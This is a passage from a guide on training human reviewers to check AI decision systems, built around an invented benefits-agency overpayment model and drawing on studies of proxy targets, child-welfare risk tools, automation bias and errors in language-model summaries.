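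None of these studies compares system-specific training with and without a general course beforehand, so the claim is plausible but unproven. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining foundational coursework on AI and its limits with practice on cases with AI and debriefing led by teachers. If the benefits agency has one day to train its reviewers, a sensible split would be an hour on AI in general and the rest on its own model's wrong flags, with someone there to tell reviewers which ones they missed.

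## Explaining the system's purpose, its limits and its data

An agency that wants to spend most of a training day on its own model must first find out what the model does. Most of this information should be in three documents. The provider's instructions for use explain what the system is for and how to operate it. The validation report gives test results and describes the test cases. The impact assessment, which the deployer writes, covers the decision, the people it affects and the data behind it. Few reviewers have time to read all three, so someone should condense them into a system brief, one or two pages on what the system is for, what data it uses and lacks, and where it fails.

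The writer shouldn't take the documents at face value. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It covers the decision, the algorithm and the input data, so a completed copy would be a good starting point. But a department that doesn't know an answer must select the lowest-scoring option, which on a risk question is the one with the least risk. A low-risk answer may therefore mean only that nobody knew. In that case the writer should put "not known" in the system brief, so that reviewers can see the gap and ask about it.

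### Purpose, score and threshold

The entry on intended purpose should name the decision the output supports and any similar decisions it doesn't support. The entry on the population tested matters because test results may not hold for other people. If the testers used only claims from people with one employer, the results don't show how accurate the model is for a cleaner who has two.

Reviewers also need to know what a score means in actual cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) evaluated a tool that gives child protection workers in a Colorado county a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of placement, not the 75% that 15 out of 20 might suggest, and even the top score of 20 meant only a 48% chance. The screen showed these percentages in a corner, but the workers appear to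 have discussed only the score. The benefits agency could avoid this problem by first telling reviewers that about 70 of every 100 flags are correct.

The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case, and choosing it is a policy decision. Suppose a higher threshold cut the flags from 1,000 a month to 600, of which 480 were correct. The share of correct flags would rise from 70% to 80%, and the number of wrong ones would fall from 300 to 120. But the agency would find only 480 of its 900 overpayments, or 53% instead of 78%. The brief should name whoever chose the threshold and give their reason. A reviewer who learns that the head of payments set it to match the team's capacity will understand that a claim just above the threshold differs very little from one just below it.

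Reviewers need the dates of both the records used to train the model and the information about the case. The developers trained the Colorado tool on referrals made between 2010 and 2014, so its newest training records were almost six years old when the trial began in November 2020. In the case information, a wage figure that was correct five weeks ago may be wrong for a claimant who has since lost a job.

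### Proxy targets

The outcome an organisation cares about is often hard to measure, so developers train the model to predict a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites work by Guerdan and colleagues on how the gap between the two produces measurement error in the outcome.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can predict its proxy target accurately and still be wrong about what matters. The paper studied a commercial model that helped US health systems choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The model predicted each patient's care costs for the following year rather than their need for care. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more to treat and insurers already have the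 cost data.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They found the gap by comparing the costs and health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

| Patients with similar risk scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
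| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, because the health system spent less on them when they were ill. Anyone who checked only the costs would have missed this and concluded that the model treated both groups alike. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and a lack of trust in the health system. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and 17.7% of them were Black. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, 46.5% were Black.

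The hospital also had primary care doctors review patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The doctors received information from each patient's records and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone. Still, the doctors corrected little of the error, even with information from the medical records.

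A doctor who learned that the score predicted cost could have asked which of her patients were ill but had low medical costs. These include people who rarely get to a clinic and end up in hospital when their illness flares up. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) but almost twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). A doctor who knew this could have looked harder at a patient with a middling score, several chronic conditions and two recent trips to the emergency department. She could not have helped patients below the 55th percentile, because the system never referred them to her.

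The provider could do much more by changing what the model predicted. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed their result on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A reviewer who asks what the model predicts, and reports a worrying answer to someone who can act on it, may therefore achieve more than by overriding the model in individual cases.

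The benefits model could have a proxy target too. Suppose its developers trained it on past claims and counted a claim as overpaid whenever the agency had demanded money back. Some of those demands were wrong, but the claimants paid because they had thrown away their payslips or didn't know they could appeal. The model then gives high scores to claims that resemble those on which the agency used to demand money. A reviewer who knows this won't treat a high score as independent confirmation of the agency's suspicions.

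### Why omitted data matter most

A reviewer can improve on a model by using information the model lacks or by knowing where it errs. If she has neither advantage, she only repeats the model's work, and statistical models have often predicted better than experts. Even a caseworker who knows the benefit rules perfectly will get the same wrong answer as the model if she starts from the same wrong monthly earnings figure.

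Suppose the benefits model receives monthly earnings but not letters from employers or corrections that the agency is still processing. Of the 800 flags on claimants who don't have two employers, 120 involve claims with a letter or pending correction on file, which clears the claimant in 90 cases. A reviewer who reads those 120 files carefully will cancel 90 wrong flags and no correct ones. Her catch rate will be 30%, even before she uses what she knows about the double counting. As Gaube and colleagues point out, catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability, and these 90 are easy to detect for anyone who knows to check for letters and pending corrections.

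De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found evidence that professionals can use such information in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool used administrative records to give them a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home or that someone would report the child again. A technical fault changed some inputs to zero, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases in which the workers had no discretion.

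The workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement, as the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low and in 15% of the others in that band.

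The workers did less well when scores were too high. Below the top band, they investigated referrals with these scores about as often as those with correct scores. In the top band, the tool labelled some referrals as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all referrals with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. A wrong overpayment flag is the same kind of error, so the study is only mildly encouraging about whether benefits reviewers would catch one.

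The hotline workers had two sources of information beyond the score. They heard the call, which was not an input to the tool, and they could look up the correct records in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage that later recruits would not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but a retrospective study can't show how much each factor contributed. The workers were also compensating for miscalculated scores, which is easier than spotting a correctly calculated prediction that will turn out to be false.

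Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence that people can combine a score with information it leaves out. In their trial, which covered 4,681 children, teams could consult the tool for randomly chosen families. The tool summarised a family's history with social services but did not use the new allegation. The workers knew what data the tool used and what it predicted, and had trained on examples. A clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score highly but not need an investigation, because the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect under state law.

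Access to the tool reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions with injuries fell by 21%, although this result was less certain (p = 0.068). Workers with the tool didn't investigate more families, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have made better choices about whom to investigate, because the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those the control group decided not to investigate. Their notes referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes, all of which help to make sense of a new allegation. But the trial only compared teams with and without a score. No group used the score without knowing its inputs, so the trial can't show whether knowing them helped.

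### Telling people what the model lacks

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to tell people which data a model lacks. The question mattered because earlier interviews had found that child-welfare call screeners were unsure what information their model had.

In one study, 664 people predicted house prices with the help of a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them: the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group received no notice of this. Another received a single notice before 12 practice houses, and a third received the same notice plus a reminder with every house. Everyone learned the true prices of the practice houses and then predicted the prices of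 12 more without feedback.

All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,800 per house, but neither form of notice significantly improved accuracy. The single notice made predictions worse among people with less experience of browsing homes. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it led these people to adjust their predictions in unhelpful ways, which the repeated reminders seemed to prevent. Experienced participants who saw the reminders relied more on a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts.

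The experiment may understate the value of a brief. Participants had only eight facts and got immediate feedback during practice, so they could work out for themselves which facts to use, whereas a caseworker may have dozens of documents and get no feedback for months. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a brief handed out on the first day will work. The agency could show the list of omitted data on screen beside each flag, and have new reviewers practise on claims with known answers.

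The list should also distinguish important omissions from trivial ones. In the housing experiment, adding the quality rating improved the model's accuracy by 6.23%, while adding the type of heating improved it by only 0.80%. The benefits brief should likewise list employers' letters first and leave out the claimant's preferred language, though the model uses neither. It should explain what a letter can change, so that a reviewer doesn't cancel a flag just because she has found a letter.

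### A brief for the benefits agency

All names, dates and figures in this brief are invented.

| Entry | Overpayment model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Picks out claims for a caseworker to check. A flag is not a finding of overpayment or fraud and does not give an amount owed. | Instructions for use |
| Population tested | 20,000 claims from 2024, nearly all from people with one employer. Results for self-employed claimants: not known. | Validation report |
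| What the score means | From 0 to 100: how closely a claim resembles past claims on which the agency demanded money back. It is not a percentage. About 70 of every 100 flags are correct. | Instructions for use; agency's own check |
| Threshold | 60. The head of payments chose it in March 2026 to give reviewers about 1,000 claims a month. | Impact assessment |
| Data used | Monthly earnings reported by employers, benefit paid, household members, past demands. | Instructions for use |
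| Data omitted | Letters from employers, corrections still in processing, payslips that arrive late. **Look for these before confirming a flag.** | Instructions for use; test claims |
| Age of the data | Training records: 2021 to 2023. Earnings: up to five weeks old. | Validation report; impact assessment |
| Known limits | Often counts wages twice when a claimant has two employers. Misses about 200 overpaid claims a month. | Agency's own check |
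| Date and version | Model version 3.2. Brief dated 5 October 2026. The payments analyst updates it. | Agency |

With this brief, the reviewer of the cleaner's claim knows that two employers are a warning sign and that she should look beyond the earnings figure. In the correspondence folder she finds a letter from the cleaning firm explaining that it reported the same wages twice. A correction is already being processed, but the model won't receive it until next month.

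The source column lets a reviewer challenge an entry and shows the analyst which entries to check after an update. Canadian departments must revise their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. A brief should follow the same rule, because a reviewer who relies on an outdated list of omissions could cancel flags for a reason that no longer applies.

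### When the provider will not disclose enough

A provider may refuse to explain its model, saying that the details are trade secrets. The Government of Canada tells departments to involve their lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy a system, and to consider whether licences would limit their ability to access and test it. This is good advice for any deployer, because deployers have much more leverage before they sign a contract.

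The contract should require the provider to disclose what the model predicts, which data it receives, the dates of its training records and its test results. It should also require notice before each update, and let the agency run its own tests and show reviewers the results. The provider can do all this without publishing its formula. In the Colorado trial, an agreement kept secret which inputs the final model used, but the full list of several hundred possible inputs was public, and the workers understood what kind of information the score summarised.

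If the agency has already bought the model, it can learn a lot from test queries. It can submit two invented claims to a test copy, identical except that one lists all the wages under one employer and the other splits the same total between two. If the model flags only the split claim, the agency has found a problem worth investigating. Changing one item at a time can also suggest which data don't affect the model's output, although an item may matter only in combination with others.

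Local validation means checking the model's output against the facts of the agency's own cases. Caseworkers could investigate a random sample of 200 flagged claims, mixed with unflagged ones, without being told which were flagged. If 140 of the flags proved correct, the agency would estimate that 70% of all flags are correct, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The agency should measure the outcome it cares about rather than the provider's proxy target. For example, a hospital could have compared patients' risk scores with their chronic illnesses, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, without knowing the model's formula.

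If the agency still does not know what the model predicts, which important data the model lacks or how often its flags are correct, it should not use the model for repayment demands, because its reviewers would have no sound basis for disagreeing with a flag. The agency would then have to find the overpayments in some other way. It might still use the flags to decide who gets a routine letter asking for recent payslips, since a wrong flag would then mean some paperwork for the claimant instead of a debt.

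### General-purpose language models

A deployer that uses a general-purpose language model usually can't fill in the entry on training data. The provider may disclose little about it, and asking the chatbot doesn't help, because its answer is also generated text that may be wrong. There is also no validation report for the agency's task unless somebody has tested the model on it.

The brief therefore has to describe the whole system that the agency has built around the model. If the agency uses a language model to summarise each claimant's correspondence for the reviewer, for example, the agency itself sets the intended purpose, and its lawyers should check whether this use gives it a provider's obligations under the AI Act. The "data used" entry should list the documents that the agency's software passes to the model, which the agency can know exactly. It should add that the model may also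 draw on its training data, so a plausible detail in a summary may not come from the file. The version entry must cover the model, its written instructions and the software that selects the documents, because a change to any of them can change the summaries.

The agency must then test the system on its own kinds of files. It could put an employer's letter that clears the claimant in each of 50 test files and count how many summaries mention it. If all 50 did, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test would also have to include badly scanned letters and long files if reviewers get those in practice.

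Summaries can also take away the reviewer's main advantage over the flagging model. She could catch 90 wrong flags because she read letters the flagging model never received. If she reads only a summary that leaves out a letter, she has no more information than the flagging model. The brief for the summariser should tell her to open the original letters before she confirms a flag.

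## Teaching reviewers where the system fails

The cleaner's reviewer learns from the system brief that the model often counts wages twice when a claimant has two employers. This is an error pattern, a recognisable kind of case on which the system is wrong much more often than usual. Someone with access to more than one reviewer's files has to find these patterns before anyone can teach them.

### Finding an error pattern

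To find a pattern, an analyst compares the system's outputs with verified outcomes and counts the errors in each type of case. The benefits agency can use the random sample of 200 flagged claims from its local validation, in which 60 flags were wrong. The analyst can sort the sample by things a reviewer would see on the file, such as the number of employers or recent correspondence. If the sample matched the month's flags exactly, 40 of the 200 claims would involve two employers, and 30 of those 40 flags would be wrong. For the whole month, the results would look like this:

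| Type of claim | Flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employers | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Other claims with a letter or pending correction on file | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| All remaining claims | 680 | 60 | 9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

A sample of 200 is small enough to show patterns that are due only to chance. Suppose the analyst divides it into 20 groups of ten claims, and the true error rate is 30% in every group. About one group will still contain six or more wrong flags. She should therefore check a suspected pattern on a fresh batch of claims before a trainer teaches it.

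She also has to describe the pattern in terms a reviewer can apply to a file. "The model performs poorly on complex employment histories" is accurate but leaves the reviewer to guess what counts as complex. A better version is "If two employers reported wages for the same month, open the wage records and check whether both entries are for the same pay." With this rule, the reviewer can see whether the condition applies before making a decision, and responds by checking the claim rather than canceling the flag.

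Software can form the groups when there are too many possibilities to try by hand. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used it to group questions about Wikipedia passages by the similarity of their text. They then looked up the most common Wikipedia categories in each group to see whether it had a clear theme, such as soccer or musicians. An analyst who groups claims this way should also check for themes, because a reviewer can't use a group identified only by a number.

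### Predictable errors and scattered errors

The two patterns in the table account for 240 of the 300 wrong flags. A reviewer who closely examines the 320 claims that fit them will find that three in four have a wrong flag. The other 60 wrong flags are scattered among 680 claims, and nothing on the file marks them out. She can't be trained to spot them, so she would have to check all 680 claims. At 20 minutes a claim, that would take about 227 hours a month, or nearly four hours for each wrong flag. That much time may be justified to stop a demand that could make a household lose its home, but the head of payments has to make that decision and pay for the hours.

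Real systems may have fewer teachable errors than the invented model. When Mozannar and colleagues analysed one of the best question-answering models of the time, they found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. For their experiment, they built a simulated AI with clearer weaknesses. An agency should be prepared for its analyst to find one useful pattern, or none, in which case the only protection is to check every flag carefully.

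A system with predictable errors can therefore be a better choice for an agency than one with fewer errors. Suppose a rival product wrongly flagged only 250 claims a month, but without any pattern. Reviewers using the current model could reduce wrong demands from 300 to 60 by checking only the two risky kinds of claim. With the rival, 250 would remain unless they checked every claim.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar argument from a study of people who worked with AIs in a simulated battle. The researchers planted a flaw in each AI. One AI stopped fighting if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood this could keep using the AI by luring enemies out of that quadrant. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one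 that is hard to predict.

### Worked examples near the error boundary

Researchers call a person's idea of where a system is reliable a mental model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short paper by Bansal and colleagues, gives a simple definition:

m: x → {T, F}

The mental model m is true for an input x if the person trusts the AI to handle x correctly, and false if she doesn't. A well-trained reviewer's m would be false for a claim with two employers and true for one with a single employer and an empty correspondence folder. Bansal and colleagues report that such models can greatly improve a team's performance. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people in Bansal's 2019 experiments had no training phase and formed their mental models by working with the AI. A caseworker who waits months to hear about an appeal could take years to learn that way.

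Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach the mental model in advance. Their software chose examples one at a time, picking the one it calculated would most improve the learner's later decisions. It also found pairs of similar cases on either side of the error boundary, the line between cases the AI handles well and cases it doesn't. For a benefits reviewer, one such pair could be two claims that each list two employers. In one, both wage entries show the same amount three days apart, and in the other the amounts differ because the claimant really worked two jobs.

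Each example in the training took the learner through four steps:

1. She decides the case as she would at work, either answering it herself or leaving it to the AI.
2. She sees the right answer, the AI's answer and which of the two she should have relied on.
3. She compares the pair of contrasting cases.
4. She writes down a rule about when to trust the AI on cases like this.

The experiment randomly divided 150 online workers into three equal groups. One group went through nine examples in this way. A second learned from examples chosen by an older method, and a third had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

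| | Nine examples | No training |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Training made no real difference overall. Trained workers were better at recognising questions they could answer themselves, but they left more questions to the AI when it was wrong. The comparison put trained workers at a disadvantage, though, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answers, and some of that group may have pressed the AI button because they already agreed with its answer.

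The written rules are the most useful part of the study for trainers, who can read each reviewer's rules and correct the wrong ones before the reviewer uses them at work. Only 25 of the 50 workers drew the right lessons from the examples. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI is good at "people" when it was good at musicians. Workers with the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5. The lessons may not explain the whole gap, because careful people may both write better rules and score higher. With the older method, only 14 of 50 workers drew the right lessons. Even workers who wrote accurate rules often didn't follow them.

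### Descriptions, practice and exposure to failures

A cheaper method is to give reviewers a short written description of each pattern, with the condition, how often the flag is wrong and what to check. Mozannar and colleagues note that domain experts have to write such guidelines and that there is no standard way to do so. They suggest starting from the rules that trainees write. The agency shouldn't expect much from the document alone, because a single notice about missing data did not significantly improve people's predictions in Holstein and colleagues' housing experiment.

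An older experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), compared a spoken or written warning with direct experience of failures. In it, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also look up the readings themselves, and they spent the first four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand.

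In the second session, all the students practised with the aid. Bahner and colleagues told them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had detected the faults.

The test lasted 100 minutes, and the aid worked correctly until the tenth fault, which it missed. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in practice. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the warned-only group had also seen it fail, and the rates were similar, at 22% and 18%. In a benefits office, missing that first fault would have left a real claimant with a debt.

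At the end of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed that diagnosis. Practice with missed faults made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen.

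Students who realized the diagnosis was wrong had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%, so a habit of checking seems to matter. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to disprove it. Reviewers therefore also need practice in drawing conclusions from what they check. A trainer could ask the cleaner's reviewer to work out the correct monthly wage from the two entries, and not accept "I checked the wage records" as an answer.

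The groups were tiny, and the participants were students in a simulator, not caseworkers. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is hard to reconcile with a fall from 80% to 18% unless "prevented" means eliminated. Training did not eliminate errors in the simulator, where nearly a fifth of the trained students still overlooked the first missed fault and most followed the wrong diagnosis. An agency can reasonably expect exposure to failures to reduce particular errors, but it should plan for those that remain.

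### Showing accuracy and confidence on the screen

Reviewers also forget what they have learned, so it may help to put a reminder beside each output. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Their earlier trial had found that wrong advice misled physicians even after a 20-hour AI course.

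The trial randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. All of them worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the treatment group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, at the top of the panel, to remind physicians that it is fallible;
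- a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, with a traffic light.

According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the traffic light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

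The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The interval ranges from a negligible benefit to one almost as large as the harm that wrong advice did in the earlier trial. The graders did not know which group a physician was in. Physicians could earn 18 points for naming the most accurate diagnosis and nine for a reasonable one, plus smaller amounts for supporting and opposing findings and next steps, according to a website that reproduces trial registrations (Syfrah, 2026).

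The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show whether physicians with the cues also rejected correct advice more often. These physicians could have gained 15.2 points on the three flawed cases and lost nothing on the three sound ones, or gained 20 and lost 4.8. A benefits agency would want to know which happened before copying the idea, because losses on sound cases would mean that reviewers were cancelling correct flags. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across signals, which should help answer this.

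Since the treatment group saw both cues, it's unclear from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case and couldn't show which ones the system had got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues also cite a study in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust at first, but much less once they had seen the model at work.

The traffic light may have worked unusually well in this trial because Qazi and colleagues planted the errors. Other language models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they are all prone to make. If all three models made the same mistake, the light could be green for the recommendation that most needed checking.

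A benefits agency can use the same idea without asking language models for their confidence. Its records show how many employers each claimant has, so its software can display "two employers: check for the same pay entered twice" next to the flag.

### Errors in text from language models

A language model's summary or recommendation can contain nine accurate sentences and one false one, whereas a flag is either right or wrong. Reviewers who use generated text therefore need to practise different checks from those they would use on flags. The examples here come from the benefits agency's correspondence summaries.

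| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A reference to an employer's letter that isn't in the folder | Open every source that matters to the decision. If one doesn't exist, disregard the statement that relies on it. |
| Real source that doesn't support the statement | A genuine letter about April's wages, cited for May's | Read the passage, and compare the person, the month and the amount with the claim. |
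| Omission | No mention of the letter that clears the claimant | List the documents in the folder before reading the summary, then tick off each one. |
| Fluent text that hides any of these | "Her earnings were consistent throughout the period" | Split the text into separate statements and find the document behind each. Mark those that have none. |

The first check is the simplest because it only requires seeing whether a document is in the folder. The second takes judgement, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that physicians got it wrong in a dangerous way. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from a language model that had searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether the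 cited sources supported it, and gave their final answer.

With the model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Checking the sources was also useful. On the questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

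When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, she kept her correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own judgements about the sources, so the study can't prove that a convincing citation changed their minds. The result is still a good reason to teach reviewers to keep checking after they find a source that supports the model. One letter may confirm what the summary claims about the cleaner's wages, while a later letter in the same folder corrects it.

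Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is nothing on the page to check. The spacecraft experiments suggest that practice with false statements won't make people look for omissions, so the agency should train reviewers on both. In an exercise on omissions, the reviewer would get a complete folder and a summary in which every sentence is accurate but the decisive letter is missing. She should list the documents in the folder before reading the summary, because afterward she may look only for the papers it mentions.

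Researchers know less about how much fluency adds to the problem. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this in the studies he reviewed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was present but much weaker among people with clinical training.

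People also accept wrong outputs that aren't written in polished prose. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

### When the training itself causes errors

The main risk of teaching specific failures is that reviewers look only for those. A benefits reviewer who has learned about double counting and missing letters may treat every other flag as safe and stop finding any of the 60 scattered errors she might once have caught. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an automated system and the ways each can fail. Even this training can't cover undiscovered failures.

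Reviewers may also come to distrust correct outputs. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in an automated system. If a vivid training session led reviewers to cancel one in ten of the 680 ordinary flags on instinct, they would stop 6 wrong demands but also 62 correct ones. They could also apply a good rule too crudely by cancelling all 320 flags that match the two patterns, even though 80 of those flags are correct.

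Reviewers can trust an AI system too much in some cases and too little in others. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. In 50 cases they rejected the AI's reasoning because it was circular or contained invented content, and in 49 of those they also did not give the final output their highest level of reliance. That caution is usually sensible, but bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. If a reviewer finds a wrong date in the AI's summary of a claim flagged for overpayment, they should correct the date and then work out whether the claimant was overpaid, because the flag may still be right.

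The trainer can best guard against both problems through the mix of practice cases. A set of 20 flagged claims could contain six wrong flags, the same proportion as in real work. Three could be double counts, two could involve letters that the model never received, and one could be an error that isn't on any list. The 14 correct flags should include one for a claimant who really did have two jobs and one for a claimant whose file contains an irrelevant letter. A reviewer can't do well on this set by cancelling every flag that looks like a known pattern, or by approving every flag that doesn't. The trainer should discuss the correct flags the reviewer cancelled as well as the wrong ones she missed.

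Like the system brief, the lessons can go out of date. Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue that developers should update an AI in ways that remain compatible with what its users expect. Suppose version 3.3 of the benefits model no longer counts wages twice but now misreads holiday pay. Reviewers trained on version 3.2 would keep scrutinizing two-employer claims, where nearly all the flags are now correct, and would approve the holiday-pay errors. The analyst therefore needs to repeat her comparison with verified outcomes before reviewers start work on the new version, and the trainer needs to tell them which old rules to drop.

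## Recognising unfair and unsafe outcomes

When the analyst compares the model's flags with verified outcomes, she should also check which claimants were wrongly flagged. A model can treat one group much worse than another without any single file looking unfair, because this kind of unfairness is a difference between the groups' error rates.

### A gap that no single file shows

Suppose 2,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly claims come from people with irregular earnings, such as cleaners and agency workers whose hours change from week to week.

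| | Irregular earnings | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct claims (not overpaid) | 1,800 | 7,300 |
| Flags | 300 | 700 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 150 |
| Share of correct claims with a wrong flag | 150 ÷ 1,800 = 8.3% | 150 ÷ 7,300 = 2.1% |

A correct claim is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if the claimant has irregular earnings, but the reviewer has little chance of noticing. In a typical batch of 20 flags, six concern people with irregular earnings and 14 concern everyone else, and each group has three wrong flags. If she tallies the mistakes she finds, the count is the same for both groups. The gap appears only when somebody divides each group's mistakes by its number of correct claims, which is 1,800 for people with irregular earnings and 7,300 for everyone else. Nearly all of those claims are among the 9,000 that she never opens.

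She might notice instead that three of the six flags on irregular earners were wrong, compared with three of the other 14. But 20 flags are too few to prove that flags on irregular earners are less reliable. Even if flags were equally reliable for both groups, three or more of the six wrong ones would fall on irregular earners by chance in more than one batch in five.

The analyst can find the gap with data she already has, without investigating any unflagged claims. Her random sample of 200 flagged claims would include about 60 from people with irregular earnings, 30 of them wrongly flagged, and 140 from everyone else, also with 30 wrong flags. For the whole month, that means about 150 wrong flags in each group. If she divides these by all the claims in each group, she gets 7.5% for people with irregular earnings and 1.9% for everyone else, which is still a fourfold gap.

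She does need to know who belongs to each group. Wage records show whose earnings are irregular, but an agency may not record claimants' ethnicity or disability, so it can't directly compare error rates for those groups. Discrimination law doesn't usually protect people with irregular earnings as such. But if most of them are women or recent migrants, the model's errors will disproportionately affect those groups too.

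### What the reviewer looks for and what the analyst counts

The reviewer's job is to look for signs of unfair treatment in each file. One sign is a reason that stands in for a protected trait. Suppose the screen gives "nine months without earnings" as the main reason for a flag, and the file shows that the claimant was on maternity leave. The model has no information about her sex, but a rule that penalises this gap will mostly affect women.

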